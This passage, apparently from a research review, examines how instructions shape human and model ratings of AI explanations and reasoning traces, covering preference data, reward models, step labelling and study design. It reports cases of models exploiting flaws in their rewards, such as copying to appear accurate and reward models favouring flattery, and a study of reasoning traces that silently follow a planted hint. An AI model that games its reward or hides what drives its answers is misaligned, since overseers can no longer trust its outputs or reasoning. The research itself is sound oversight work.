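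The researchers scored the judges on how consistently they ranked consequential steps above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.02, and a perfect judge could reach only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. With the first instruction, all four judges did about as well as chance. With the second, the best judge scored 0.065, roughly three times its earlier score but still far below 0.6.

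Training on thousands of measured steps helped more. Trained judges scored up to 0.30, about half the possible maximum, on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but reached only 0.10 on traces that ended in the right answer. Du and colleagues suspect that the gap arises partly because traces with wrong answers are easier to judge, since the consequential step is often the one that states the answer.

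People have different knowledge and habits from a Qwen model, so we can't infer from these scores how well human raters would do. But the scores suggest that the text contains some clues to a step's importance, which a reader could learn from enough examples with measured answers. Reading more traces alone doesn't seem to be enough, since accuracy did not improve significantly over the 50 questions in Levy and colleagues' study.

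### Traces written for users

Researchers could ask models to write traces that are easier to judge than ordinary ones. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a Llama model divide its solutions to school mathematics problems into self-contained steps. Each step had labelled parts, such as its goal, the facts it relied on and its result. Users could click on a part to see which earlier parts it depended on.

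The experiment compared this format with ordinary step-by-step solutions. Each participant checked four solutions, two right and two wrong, and could correct a mistake by telling the model where it had gone wrong. 80 people remained after exclusions for failed attention checks or copied text.

| Measure | New format (37 people) | Ordinary format (43 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use (out of 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |
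| Usefulness (out of 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Trust (out of 7) | 6.13 | 6.03 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions successfully corrected | 36% | 60% |

Only the differences in ease of use and usefulness were significant. Schröppel used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the expected direction, for the ratings, but a two-sided test for the two performance measures. With a two-sided test, the reported statistics give a p-value of about 0.04 for ease of use and 0.09 for usefulness, so only ease of use would still be significant.

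The correction rates cover only the people who spotted at least one mistake. Those were 13 of the 37 people with the new format (35%) and 24 of the 43 with the ordinary one (56%). A gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the formats were equally good, so it suggests a problem with the new format but doesn't establish one. The model also wrote a separate set of solutions for each format, and the mistakes in one set may have been harder to spot.

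The new traces were about three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that this may have cancelled out the benefits of their structure. The tidy layout may also have made the solutions look more reliable than they were, although trust hardly differed between the groups. As in the chess experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, people's ratings were a poor measure of what the explanations helped them do.

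### What instructions can and cannot supply

Better instructions could improve judgments that depend only on the trace and the facts supplied with it. The available scores for R1's traces in Bhambri and colleagues' study all lie between 3.33 and 3.46, whether the statement was about confusion, gaps or consistency. Raters may have formed one general impression of a long, untidy text and based every score on it. Instructions could define a gap as a step that uses a fact found neither in the passage nor earlier in the trace, and require raters to mark each gap before giving a score. A messy but complete trace could then score low for clarity and high for completeness.

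The same approach might help people catch mistakes. Schröppel's participants had everything they needed to check the arithmetic, yet they misjudged about a third of the solutions. They might have done better if the task had required them to work out each result before seeing the model's. Nobody has tested either change on these traces, but raters can do what each one requires.

Judgments about influence are harder to improve. Instructions can define an "important" step as one that changes the next sentence or as one that changes the final answer, but researchers have to run the model to learn that, for example, it had a 52% chance of reaching its answer before a step and a 94% chance after it. They could then show raters those figures next to the trace. Raters could still usefully judge what the influential step says, for instance whether it corrects a real error.

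Some influences on a model's answer are not visible in its reasoning text. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They collected 40 reasoning traces in which the model chose that answer without mentioning the hint. Then they removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of each trace and let it continue. The more of the trace they included, the more often the model chose the wrong answer, and usually no single sentence caused the change.

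The hint made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, so it may have reconsidered its reasoning less. A rater who sees only one trace can't tell that a "Wait" is missing, however carefully the instructions describe faithfulness. To see the difference, raters would need traces for the same questions with and without the hint.

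## How do labelling instructions enter preference data about reasoning?

People's judgments of reasoning can also become training data. Raters follow written instructions to compare two or more outputs from a model and record which they prefer. A company uses these records, called preference data, to train a reward model, a second model that scores outputs. The company then trains the original model to write outputs that get high scores. The original model is never given the raters' instructions, but it learns from choices raters made while following them.

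### From choices to rewards

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, set out for language models. If output A has reward r(A) and output B has reward r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is modelled as the logistic function of A's reward minus B's. If the rewards are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

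Suppose reasoning trace A scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.2 for readability, while trace B scores 0.6 and 0.9. Raters told to put correctness first might give it a weight of 3 and readability 1, while raters told to put readability first might reverse those weights.

| | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness first | 3 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.2 = 3.2 | 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.9 = 2.7 | +0.5 | 62% |
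| Readability first | 1 × 1.0 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.3 | −1.7 | 15% |

If the company pools equal numbers of labels from the two groups, raters prefer A in 39% of comparisons. The corresponding reward difference is ln(0.39/0.61), or about −0.45, so the reward model ranks B higher. Because the readability group has the stronger preference, A would rank higher only if the correctness group supplied at least 74% of the labels.

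The last stage of training can magnify the difference. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour:

R = r − β × log(π/ρ),

where π is the probability that the trained model writes a given output, ρ is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A model that maximises R on average writes each output with a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β). If the original model was equally likely to write A or B, and β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.45 makes the trained model write B about 99% of the time. With labels from the correctness group alone, it would write A about 99% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but the calculation shows how a 61-to-39 split among raters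 could turn into nearly uniform behaviour.

### Instructions for comparing outputs

Ziegler and colleagues hired raters through the company Scale AI to choose the best of four outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They gave the raters written instructions and about 100 example comparisons that the researchers had labelled themselves.

The raters agreed with the researchers less often than the researchers agreed with one another. When choosing the most positive continuation of a story or the best summary of a post, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The raters agreed with the researchers 38% of the time on stories and 46% on summaries. After a kappa-style correction for chance, agreement was 0.47 among the researchers, while agreement between researchers and raters was 0.17 on stories and 0.28 on summaries.

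Ziegler and colleagues told raters of summaries to penalise inaccuracy but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained models became what the researchers call "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Raters preferred the models' summaries to those written by people, but not to those of a simple program that copied the first three sentences of an article.

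The gap in the instructions may explain the copying, since copying is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers also suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick check on accuracy. An extra group told to penalise copying could have helped separate these explanations, but the study did not include one.

OpenAI supervised its raters more closely when it trained InstructGPT, a set of models that follow users' requests. The company screened raters, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. One selection criterion was agreement with the researchers' own labels, with a soft threshold of 75%, according to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

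Raters selected with a screening test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, while raters from the same suppliers who had not taken the test agreed 77.3% of the time. Screening therefore didn't produce unusually high agreement among the raters, although it may have brought their judgments closer to the researchers' own.

Ouyang and colleagues also changed the order of raters' priorities after collecting the labels used to train the reward model. For the final evaluations, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

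Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year. Bai and others, whose work Coyne describes, mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select raters for agreement.

Some current advice also leaves raters to decide how much weight to give each criterion. Mercor's *design a data pipeline*, a guide from a company that supplies training data, recommends asking which response is "most useful, accurate, or satisfying overall". A rater who finds trace A more accurate and trace B more satisfying must decide which matters more. Mercor's *write great instructions* also recommends showing raters good and bad examples, with reasons for each. Such examples could settle how to weigh the criteria, though raters could also anchor on them.

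Amazon has published a rubric that a language model uses to rate the "logical cohesion" of answers. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, an answer that presents facts without drawing conclusions counts as cohesive by default. The model being rated could therefore avoid penalties by leaving out its reasoning, unless the judge decides the question required it. The rubric is for evaluating models and doesn't show what instructions Amazon gave the people who labelled its training data.

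### Instructions for judging steps

Raters can also judge a reasoning trace one step at a time, which researchers call process supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems, all written by a version of GPT-4. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on whether the final answer was right. They then used each model to pick the best of 100 solutions to each of 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the other.

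The researchers published the instructions they gave raters. For most of the data, raters marked each step "Great" (positive), "Okay" (neutral) or "Bad" (negative). A "Great" step had to be correct, suited to its context, insightful and verifiable in about 30 seconds. If a rater needed pencil and paper to check a step, it was "Bad", even if it was right. An "Okay" step was reasonable but added nothing, such as one that restated the problem.

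These labels measure more than correctness. In one example from the instructions, a solution tries to find the last digit of 2^10,000 by working through the powers of 2 one at a time. Raters could mark the early steps "Great", but somewhere between 2^6 and 2^10 they were to switch to "Okay" if the solution still hadn't stated that the last digits repeat. The later calculations are still correct, but they waste time. A correct step that takes too long to verify gets the same label as an arithmetic mistake, so a reward model trained on these labels learns to score reasoning higher when raters can check it quickly.

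The paper's main text describes the neutral label differently, as marking ambiguous steps, such as those that are subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor suggestions. Someone who read only that description would misunderstand many of the neutral labels.

Whether neutral steps counted as positive or negative made little difference to the results. The reward model picked correct solutions to 78.2% of 500 test problems when they counted as positive and 77.4% when they counted as negative, a difference of four problems. The test scored only final answers, so it couldn't show whether the choice affected how readable the selected solutions were. The researchers also counted the hard-to-verify steps as negative both times.

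Like OpenAI's other raters, these people had to match the researchers' judgment. They first labelled 30 test questions, and only raters who agreed with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time could continue. Lightman and colleagues later removed raters whose work had declined too much.

Other projects define a bad step differently. The annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) looked for the first "significant error", meaning incorrect reasoning or a step that makes the right solution unreachable unless someone revises that step. All later steps counted as incorrect. In *LeanPRM* (2026), a program translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and then checks it. The labels mark the first step that is not justified. ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding mistakes in solutions, counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid.

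| Labelling rule | A true step with too little explanation |
|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | Negative if a rater can't verify it quickly |
| *AutoPRM* | Correct if it doesn't block the solution |
| *LeanPRM* | Incorrect if it lacks a justification |
| ProcessBench | An error only if it affects validity |

*LeanPRM* attributes most of a gap in its model's ProcessBench results to this difference, but does not test the idea directly. The model reported an error too early in 158 solutions after 532 training updates, 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. A model that objects to missing justifications should report errors early, but the labelling rule stayed the same, so it doesn't easily explain such a large jump over the last 50 updates.

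Definitions of step correctness can conflict over solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) points out that earlier work had no formal definition and proposes one under which the final answer is right if every step is correct and wrong if any step is incorrect. By this definition, a solution with the right answer has no incorrect steps, however poor its reasoning, but Lightman and colleagues wanted step labels partly to catch such solutions.

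Researchers increasingly replace human step labels with automatic ones, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes recent work using formal verification tools. This removes disagreement between raters, but someone still has to decide what counts as an error. In one *LeanPRM* example, a step uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The step's translation into Lean referred to the theorem in a form that the Lean library didn't accept, so the program labelled a valid step as incorrect.

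### Three roles for raters

Before writing instructions, a company has to decide why raters' opinions should count. Coyne distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can be extensions of the designers, applying the designers' preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. They can be sources of evidence, helping the designers learn facts or what a community thinks. Or they can be authorities, who represent the public and have some right to decide how the system should behave.

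These roles call for different instructions, as the following questions about reasoning traces show. They adapt Coyne's examples, which concern other kinds of output.

| Role | Possible question | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which trace best fits our guidelines? | People who judge as the designers do |
| Evidence about facts | Given what you know, is this step true? | People with relevant expertise |
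| Evidence about a community's views | Would most users find this trace clear? | A representative sample, or people who know users well |
| Authority | Should the system be allowed to hide its reasoning here? | A random, representative group |

How to interpret disagreement also depends on the raters' role. Under the extension role, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made a mistake, as in the prescriptive studies that Röttger and colleagues describe. If raters are there to show what a community thinks or to exercise authority, removing those who disagree defeats the purpose of asking them.

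Coyne classes Ziegler and colleagues' work and InstructGPT as examples of extension, and Bai and others' work as an example of evidence. InstructGPT does not fit cleanly, because in some of the instructions OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whether to apply the company's standards, the community's or their own. Coyne suggests that such gaps may partly explain why raters often disagree, but calls for experiments on how instructions affect raters.

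Coyne proposes collecting separate judgments for separate qualities. For reasoning traces, experts could judge whether each step is correct and ordinary users could judge whether it is clear. The company would then set the weights of 3 and 1 openly, whereas now each rater may choose them privately. Coyne acknowledges that this doesn't settle who should choose the weights, since the company could decide alone, consult evidence or defer to the public.

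### Preferences that change when asked again

All three roles assume that raters have an opinion to give. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels don't record a settled preference. One rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to defeat a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which the researchers considered equivalent. Across three pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100. The paper's small survey on wording adds little to this evidence.

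Raters' inconsistency can affect the final labels. The less consistent half of raters gave harm ratings that averaged 13.2 points lower than those of the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the effect of this filtering. Removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much.

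The new verdicts are not necessarily better. Someone who gives every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, so filtering for consistency may favour people who see harm everywhere. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves reward models. They also point out that repeating a question can't reveal a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researcher meant something else, a problem that requires fixing the instruction.

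Checking raters against an expert has a different weakness. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse a model in which raters sometimes judge carefully and sometimes flip a coin, and compare expert checks with checks of each rater's consistency. The two traces from the worked example show why the choice of check matters. Suppose that the expert puts correctness first and that every choice is an independent draw from the Bradley-Terry probabilities:

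| Rater | Agrees with the expert | Makes the same choice twice |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, correctness first | 53% | 53% |
| Careful, readability first | 42% | 74% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |

The expert check ranks the careful rater who values readability below someone who picks at random. That is the right result if the company wants everyone to put correctness first, but if it wants to know what users prefer, the check would remove a legitimate opinion.

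### Persuasive arguments and biased rewards

A reasoning trace is also an argument for its answer, and reading it can change what a rater thinks of that answer. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how plausible answers to common-sense questions were. Raters saw a GPT-4o argument for the answer, one against it, or both. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

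| Answer | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, right | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social questions, wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| General questions, right | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| General questions, wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments for an answer raised its rating when it was wrong but lowered it when it was right. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers wonder whether it is only plausible. The gap between right and wrong answers shrank by more than 40%, from 1.77 to 1.03 points for social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 for general ones. The ratings with and without arguments came from different people, which could account for some of the change.

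If reasoning traces have the same effect, raters who compare two traces will prefer the one with the right answer less often, and the reward model will learn a smaller difference between the two. Raters are harder to persuade in mathematics than on common-sense questions, at least when they can check the work. Lightman and colleagues also gave their raters the correct final answers, which should have made wrong solutions less persuasive.

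A reward model can also exaggerate preferences that are weak in its training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more like a list or heavier in jargon. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. On average, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and in more than half of cases for vagueness and jargon. The models strongly preferred lists as well, but so did people, and the two disagreed in only about 15% of those cases.

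In a sample of the data used to train these models, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. To test whether the data caused the biases, the researchers trained the models further on added examples in which the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the training overcorrected.

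Changing the labels therefore changed what the reward models scored highly. Raters told to mark down jargon might produce similar labels, but Bharadwaj and colleagues generated theirs automatically. They also studied single answers to short questions, not long reasoning traces.

### Evidence from reasoning itself

For reasoning, the link from labels to reward models is the best tested. Lightman and colleagues compared training on labels for individual steps with training on a single label for the whole solution. Their main comparison used different solutions for the two kinds of label, so they ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. A large reward model replaced the human raters and labelled either every step up to the first mistake or the solution as a whole. Small reward models trained on the step labels picked correct solutions more often, whatever the amount of training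 data.

The evidence that instructions affect labels is much weaker. The four rules for an unexplained step could clearly produce different labels for the same trace, but none of these projects tested this by giving raters different instructions for the same traces. The evidence that wording matters comes from studies of other material, including highlighted words and hate speech.

Lightman and colleagues used their reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, so their results don't show how reward models affect trained behaviour. They cite earlier work by Uesato and others as evidence that supervising steps makes models less likely to reach right answers through wrong reasoning. That work concerns whether people judge steps or final answers, not how the instructions describe a good step. The copying that Ziegler and colleagues saw is more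 relevant to how instructions affect trained behaviour, but it involved summaries rather than reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues also argue that process supervision is more likely to produce interpretable reasoning, because it rewards models for following a process that people endorse. Given their instructions, a model trained this way would plausibly write steps that people can verify in 30 seconds. But the labels could not reward steps for describing how the model reached its answer, because the raters had no way to judge this. Readers do little better than chance at picking out which sentences influenced a model.

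## How can a study keep its instructions from deciding its result?

Suppose researchers want to compare highlighted words with written reasons as explanations of a fact-checking model's answers. If they give raters only one instruction, the ratings may reflect that instruction as much as the explanations. In Chiang and Lee's experiment, changing the instruction reversed a close ranking. A better study would use several instructions and measure how much the ratings differ between them.

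### From the claim to the instructions

The researchers first have to name the property they want to measure. "Better" is too vague, and raters can't judge faithfulness from the text alone. A workable choice is how easily a reader can check the model's answer against the source sentences.

Researchers also have to decide how general their claim should be. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, imagine two titles for the same brain-scan study. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak"; in the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. The second title is more interesting, but it needs evidence that the result would hold for other words. Similarly, "written reasons scored higher under our instruction" is a much narrower claim than "people find written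 reasons easier to check".

To support the broader claim, the researchers need several instructions that they would accept as measures of the same property. They might write four:

- a plain question about how easy the answer is to check;
- the same question with a rubric that describes each score;
- a question about how much work the explanation leaves to the reader;
- the plain question, preceded by a request to find the relevant source sentence.

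A question about which explanation is more pleasant to read would not belong on the list, because it measures something else. A language model could draft more versions, but the researchers would have to check them. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 239 sets of guidelines, and more than half contained faults, though the share was higher among published guidelines.

Each rater receives one randomly chosen instruction, since someone who has read two might apply both. The rater then scores a written reason and a set of highlights for the same answer, in random order. For the worked examples, the researchers could prepare 20 scored explanations, ten of each kind, that vary in length, subject and quality. Each rater sees one of each kind, chosen at random, so an odd feature of one example affects only a few raters.

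*Metastudies for robust tests of theory* (Baribault, Donkin and colleagues, 2018) recommends randomising as many incidental features of an experiment as possible. The researcher still chooses the range to draw from, which limits the conclusion. If all 20 examples are about pop music, the study can't show what would happen with examples about medicine.

A study also needs to vary the answers that the model explains. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) discusses an experiment on reactions to crime that used four professionally made videos. The researchers had kept many details the same, but the results might not apply to other depictions of crime. A random sample of real material would be more representative, but the feature of interest would then vary along with other features. In the fact-checking study, both methods explain the same answers,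 so a preference for one method can't come from differences between the answers. Written reasons will still usually be longer than highlights, so length could account for part of any preference.

### Why more raters are not enough

Suppose each rater contributes one number, the score for the written reason minus the score for the highlights. Across all the instructions that the researchers would accept, the true average of this difference varies with variance τ². This is the interaction between method and instruction. Differences between raters and between answers add a residual variance σ². With n independent ratings spread evenly over k randomly chosen instructions, the error variance of the overall average is

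V = τ²/k + σ²/n.

If τ² is 0.04 and σ² is 1.0, the results are as follows:

| Instructions (k) | Ratings (n) | From the interaction | From the ratings | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.040 | 0.002 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 0.040 | 0.0002 | 0.0402 |
| 4 | 500 | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 32 | 0.010 | 0.031 | 0.041 |

With a single instruction, the error variance cannot fall below 0.04, however many raters take part. Spreading 500 ratings over four instructions reduces it to 0.012. Even 32 ratings, eight under each of four instructions, give a slightly more precise estimate than 500 under one.

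A researcher with 500 ratings under one instruction would normally consider only the 0.002 and report a margin of error of 0.09 points, but the margin for a claim about instructions in general is 0.40 points. If the two methods were equally good on average, this researcher would still find a statistically significant difference about two-thirds of the time.

Westfall and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated brain-scan studies in which responses varied moderately from one stimulus to another. Accounting for that variation reduced the standardised effect by an average of 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample from a larger population but seldom do the same for stimuli or tasks, and that this can greatly increase the number of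 false positives.

The value of 0.04 is only an illustration. If the interaction variance were 0.0004, one instruction would give an error variance of 0.0024 and four would give 0.0021, so the extra versions would hardly be worth writing. But a study with only one instruction can't show how large the interaction variance is.

### Results for each version

An average over four instructions can hide a disagreement between them. Suppose the study collects 125 ratings under each instruction and gets these invented results:

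| Instruction | Written reasons minus highlights |
|---|---|
| Plain question | +0.42 |
| Question with rubric | +0.35 |
| Work left to the reader | +0.31 |
| Find the source sentence first | −0.24 |
| Average | +0.21 |

Each of the four results has a margin of error of about 0.18. If the instruction made no difference, the highest and lowest would typically be about 0.18 apart by chance, but they are 0.66 apart.

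Pooling all 500 ratings would give written reasons a lead of 0.21, with a margin of error of 0.09. If the researchers treat the four instructions as a random sample, the margin grows to 0.48, partly because four results are too few to estimate the spread well. That is larger than the lead, so they can't say which method people would prefer under a typical instruction. Written reasons were rated higher under three instructions and lower under the one that made raters look for the evidence themselves. Those raters may have already done the work that a written reason saves, or they may have noticed more of its mistakes, and a follow-up study could test both explanations.

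*Stimulus Plots* (Simonsohn, 2025) describes a study of whether people chose Black partners more often when the partners were photographed in expansive poses. On average, the pose seemed to make no difference, with partners chosen 23% of the time in one pose and 22% in the other. But about half of the individual partners showed a significant effect in one direction or the other. Participants chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% of the time in an expansive one.

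Simonsohn disagrees with Baribault and colleagues about how to choose versions. Baribault and colleagues want to sample widely and at random, because adding versions improves the test more than adding data points. Simonsohn thinks five to ten carefully chosen versions can be more than enough, and that the aim should be to learn why an effect occurs. He also sees no reason to assume that the effects of different versions are spread evenly around their average. If he is right, the margin of 0.48 is doubtful, which is another reason to report all four results.

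Researchers should choose the versions of their instructions before they see any ratings. Otherwise, they could drop whichever version hurts their preferred method. Reiter and colleagues describe work by Cummins in which language models simulated people's survey answers. Across 66 set-ups, the correlation with the pattern of real answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher who picked a set-up after seeing the results could have reported almost any correlation in that range.

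### What other safeguards detect, and what they cost

Several instructions can share a fault, such as a word that raters misunderstand. Interviews in which people think aloud while answering can reveal such faults. For *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), researchers interviewed nine people for about an hour each. Some ignored the definition of fairness they were given and used their own, so the researchers rewrote parts of the survey and added two questions. Interviews with 11 people for *PREVis* (2024), a questionnaire about how readable charts are, led its designers to drop 11 items and replace "cluttered" with "crowded" and "messy".

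Interviews don't always find many problems. For *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), five students tried a questionnaire about AI explanations and the researchers made only minor changes, which is weak evidence that the questions were clear. If one rater in ten misreads a question, there is a 59% chance that five interviews will miss the problem and a 31% chance that 11 will. Interviews also can't show how much a misunderstanding changes the scores.

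Hiding the source of an explanation prevents raters from judging a text more leniently because they think a person wrote it, as Nahar and colleagues' participants apparently did. It takes almost no effort, but it doesn't reveal how much the label would have mattered. To measure that, researchers have to show the label to some raters, which requires more people. Hiding the source is also a poor choice if real users will know it and the study is meant to predict their reactions. Raters may also recognise the source anyway, for instance from a language model's style.

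A placebic comparison can detect whether raters reward the mere presence of an explanation. In the fact-checking study, the placebic written explanation might be "The answer follows from the two sentences", and the placebic highlighting might mark random words. A group with no explanation can't serve as the comparison for every question. In the final survey by Shymanski and colleagues, people who had received no explanations skipped statements such as "I was satisfied with the AI agent's explanations." Adding two placebic versions doubles the number of conditions, so the study needs more raters. If raters score the real explanations higher than the placebic ones, that shows only that the content matters to them, not that it helps them.

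To learn whether an explanation helps people, researchers can test them. Xuan and colleagues asked participants whether a credit model's score would rise or fall if one fact about an applicant changed, and which single change would bring the score to 50. In the fact-checking study, researchers could ask raters to predict the model's answer if "1997" in the source became "1998", then run the model to check their predictions. They could also include wrong answers and count how many the raters catch. Both tests would reveal when people like an explanation but can't use it. The tests take longer than a rating, and how well participants do depends on what they already know.

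Researchers need little more than an appendix to publish their full instructions and worked examples, along with the screens raters saw and the order of the questions. Others can then find faults the researchers missed and repeat the study with one thing changed, though publishing these materials can't repair ratings already collected.

### Do language models avoid the problem?

Language models can rate thousands of explanations under many instructions, at little cost and without fatigue. But their ratings also depend on how researchers set up the task.

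When Reiter and colleagues had each of seven models repeat the same task three times, the labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. When they changed the task design but kept the model, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across all 84 combinations of model and design. A researcher who repeated only one set-up would have found the labels reliable and missed this variation.

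Asking the models how confident they were did not solve the problem. Their stated confidence matched their agreement with their own repeated labels much better than their agreement with people. Asking for a confidence score also raised the share of tweets they called offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Showing six tweets at once raised the share labelled as hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so no single correction would work for all models.

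*JudgeSense* (2026) tested the effect of wording, which Reiter and colleagues had kept constant. It used 880 items and 25 models that judge other models' output. Each item came with two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, the researchers compared how closely each model's judgments agreed across the two wordings with how closely they agreed when the wording stayed the same. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, and on two the drop exceeded the threshold the researchers had set for a practically meaningful effect. Within one family of models, larger models were not consistently more stable.

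The rubric may also influence a model's verdict independently of the text being judged. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) predicted models' verdicts better than chance from the rubric alone, without the response. This could be a bias, but some criteria are also easier to meet than others. Most explanations of the album's release date will mention a year, and few will discuss how reliable the source is, so even a good judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the rubric. The paper does not claim to have shown that the rubric text causes the verdicts.

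Source labels can have a large effect on ratings when they suggest what the author ought to think. In Germani and Spitale (2025), *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, four models rated their agreement with each of 4,800 statements on social and political topics, once without a source and nine times with different stated authors. Without a source, average agreement was mostly above 90%. Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. In the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner, it fell by 6.2 percentage points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. That model's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because a Chinese author would be expected to support the One-China principle.

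These scores measure agreement with opinions, so they don't show that models would misjudge an explanation's quality. The models in Nahar and colleagues' study hardly reacted to labels naming a human or an AI as the author. Still, hiding the source is as sensible a precaution with models as with people.

Only one of these comparisons used explanations. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) had people and GPT-3.5 rate 300 human-written explanations for informativeness and clarity on a scale from 1 to 7. Mechanical Turk workers hardly agreed with one another (0.139 on a chance-corrected measure), so the researchers hired graduate students, trained them with examples of low, moderate and high quality, and tested them. The students' agreement was 0.721. GPT-3.5 also received examples of high and low scores.

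Huang and colleagues compared the ratings using a measure on which 1 means every label matches. GPT-3.5 scored between 0.36 and 0.58 on the full seven-point scale, and between 0.85 and 1.00 when they reduced the scale to "low" and "high". The two-level results look better than they are because most explanations were "high". For explanations of hateful posts, labelling every explanation "high" would have scored 0.96 on both qualities, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.97 and 0.95.

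The choice of examples affected GPT-3.5 too. Huang and colleagues replaced its fixed examples with the scored explanation most similar to the one it was rating. This increased its average error on the seven-point scale for both qualities in all three datasets. When GPT-3.5 had to choose the better of two explanations, the similar examples helped on average, though not in every dataset.

Current models are far ahead of GPT-3.5 and may well handle a seven-point scale better. But a stronger model that learns the same standard from the same examples would also learn any fault in it. Researchers who use models as raters therefore need to try several versions of the instructions, just as those who use human raters do. Doing so costs less with models; Huang and colleagues paid $2 for GPT-3.5's ratings and $450 for the students'.

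### People who check a model's ratings

In a common compromise, a model suggests the labels and people correct them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked greenhouse gas figures in ten tables from company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

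Half the participants, chosen at random, had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the others, so they let more errors through but also made fewer unnecessary changes. They were about as accurate overall (68%, compared with 66% for the others), and the difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for participants' characteristics.

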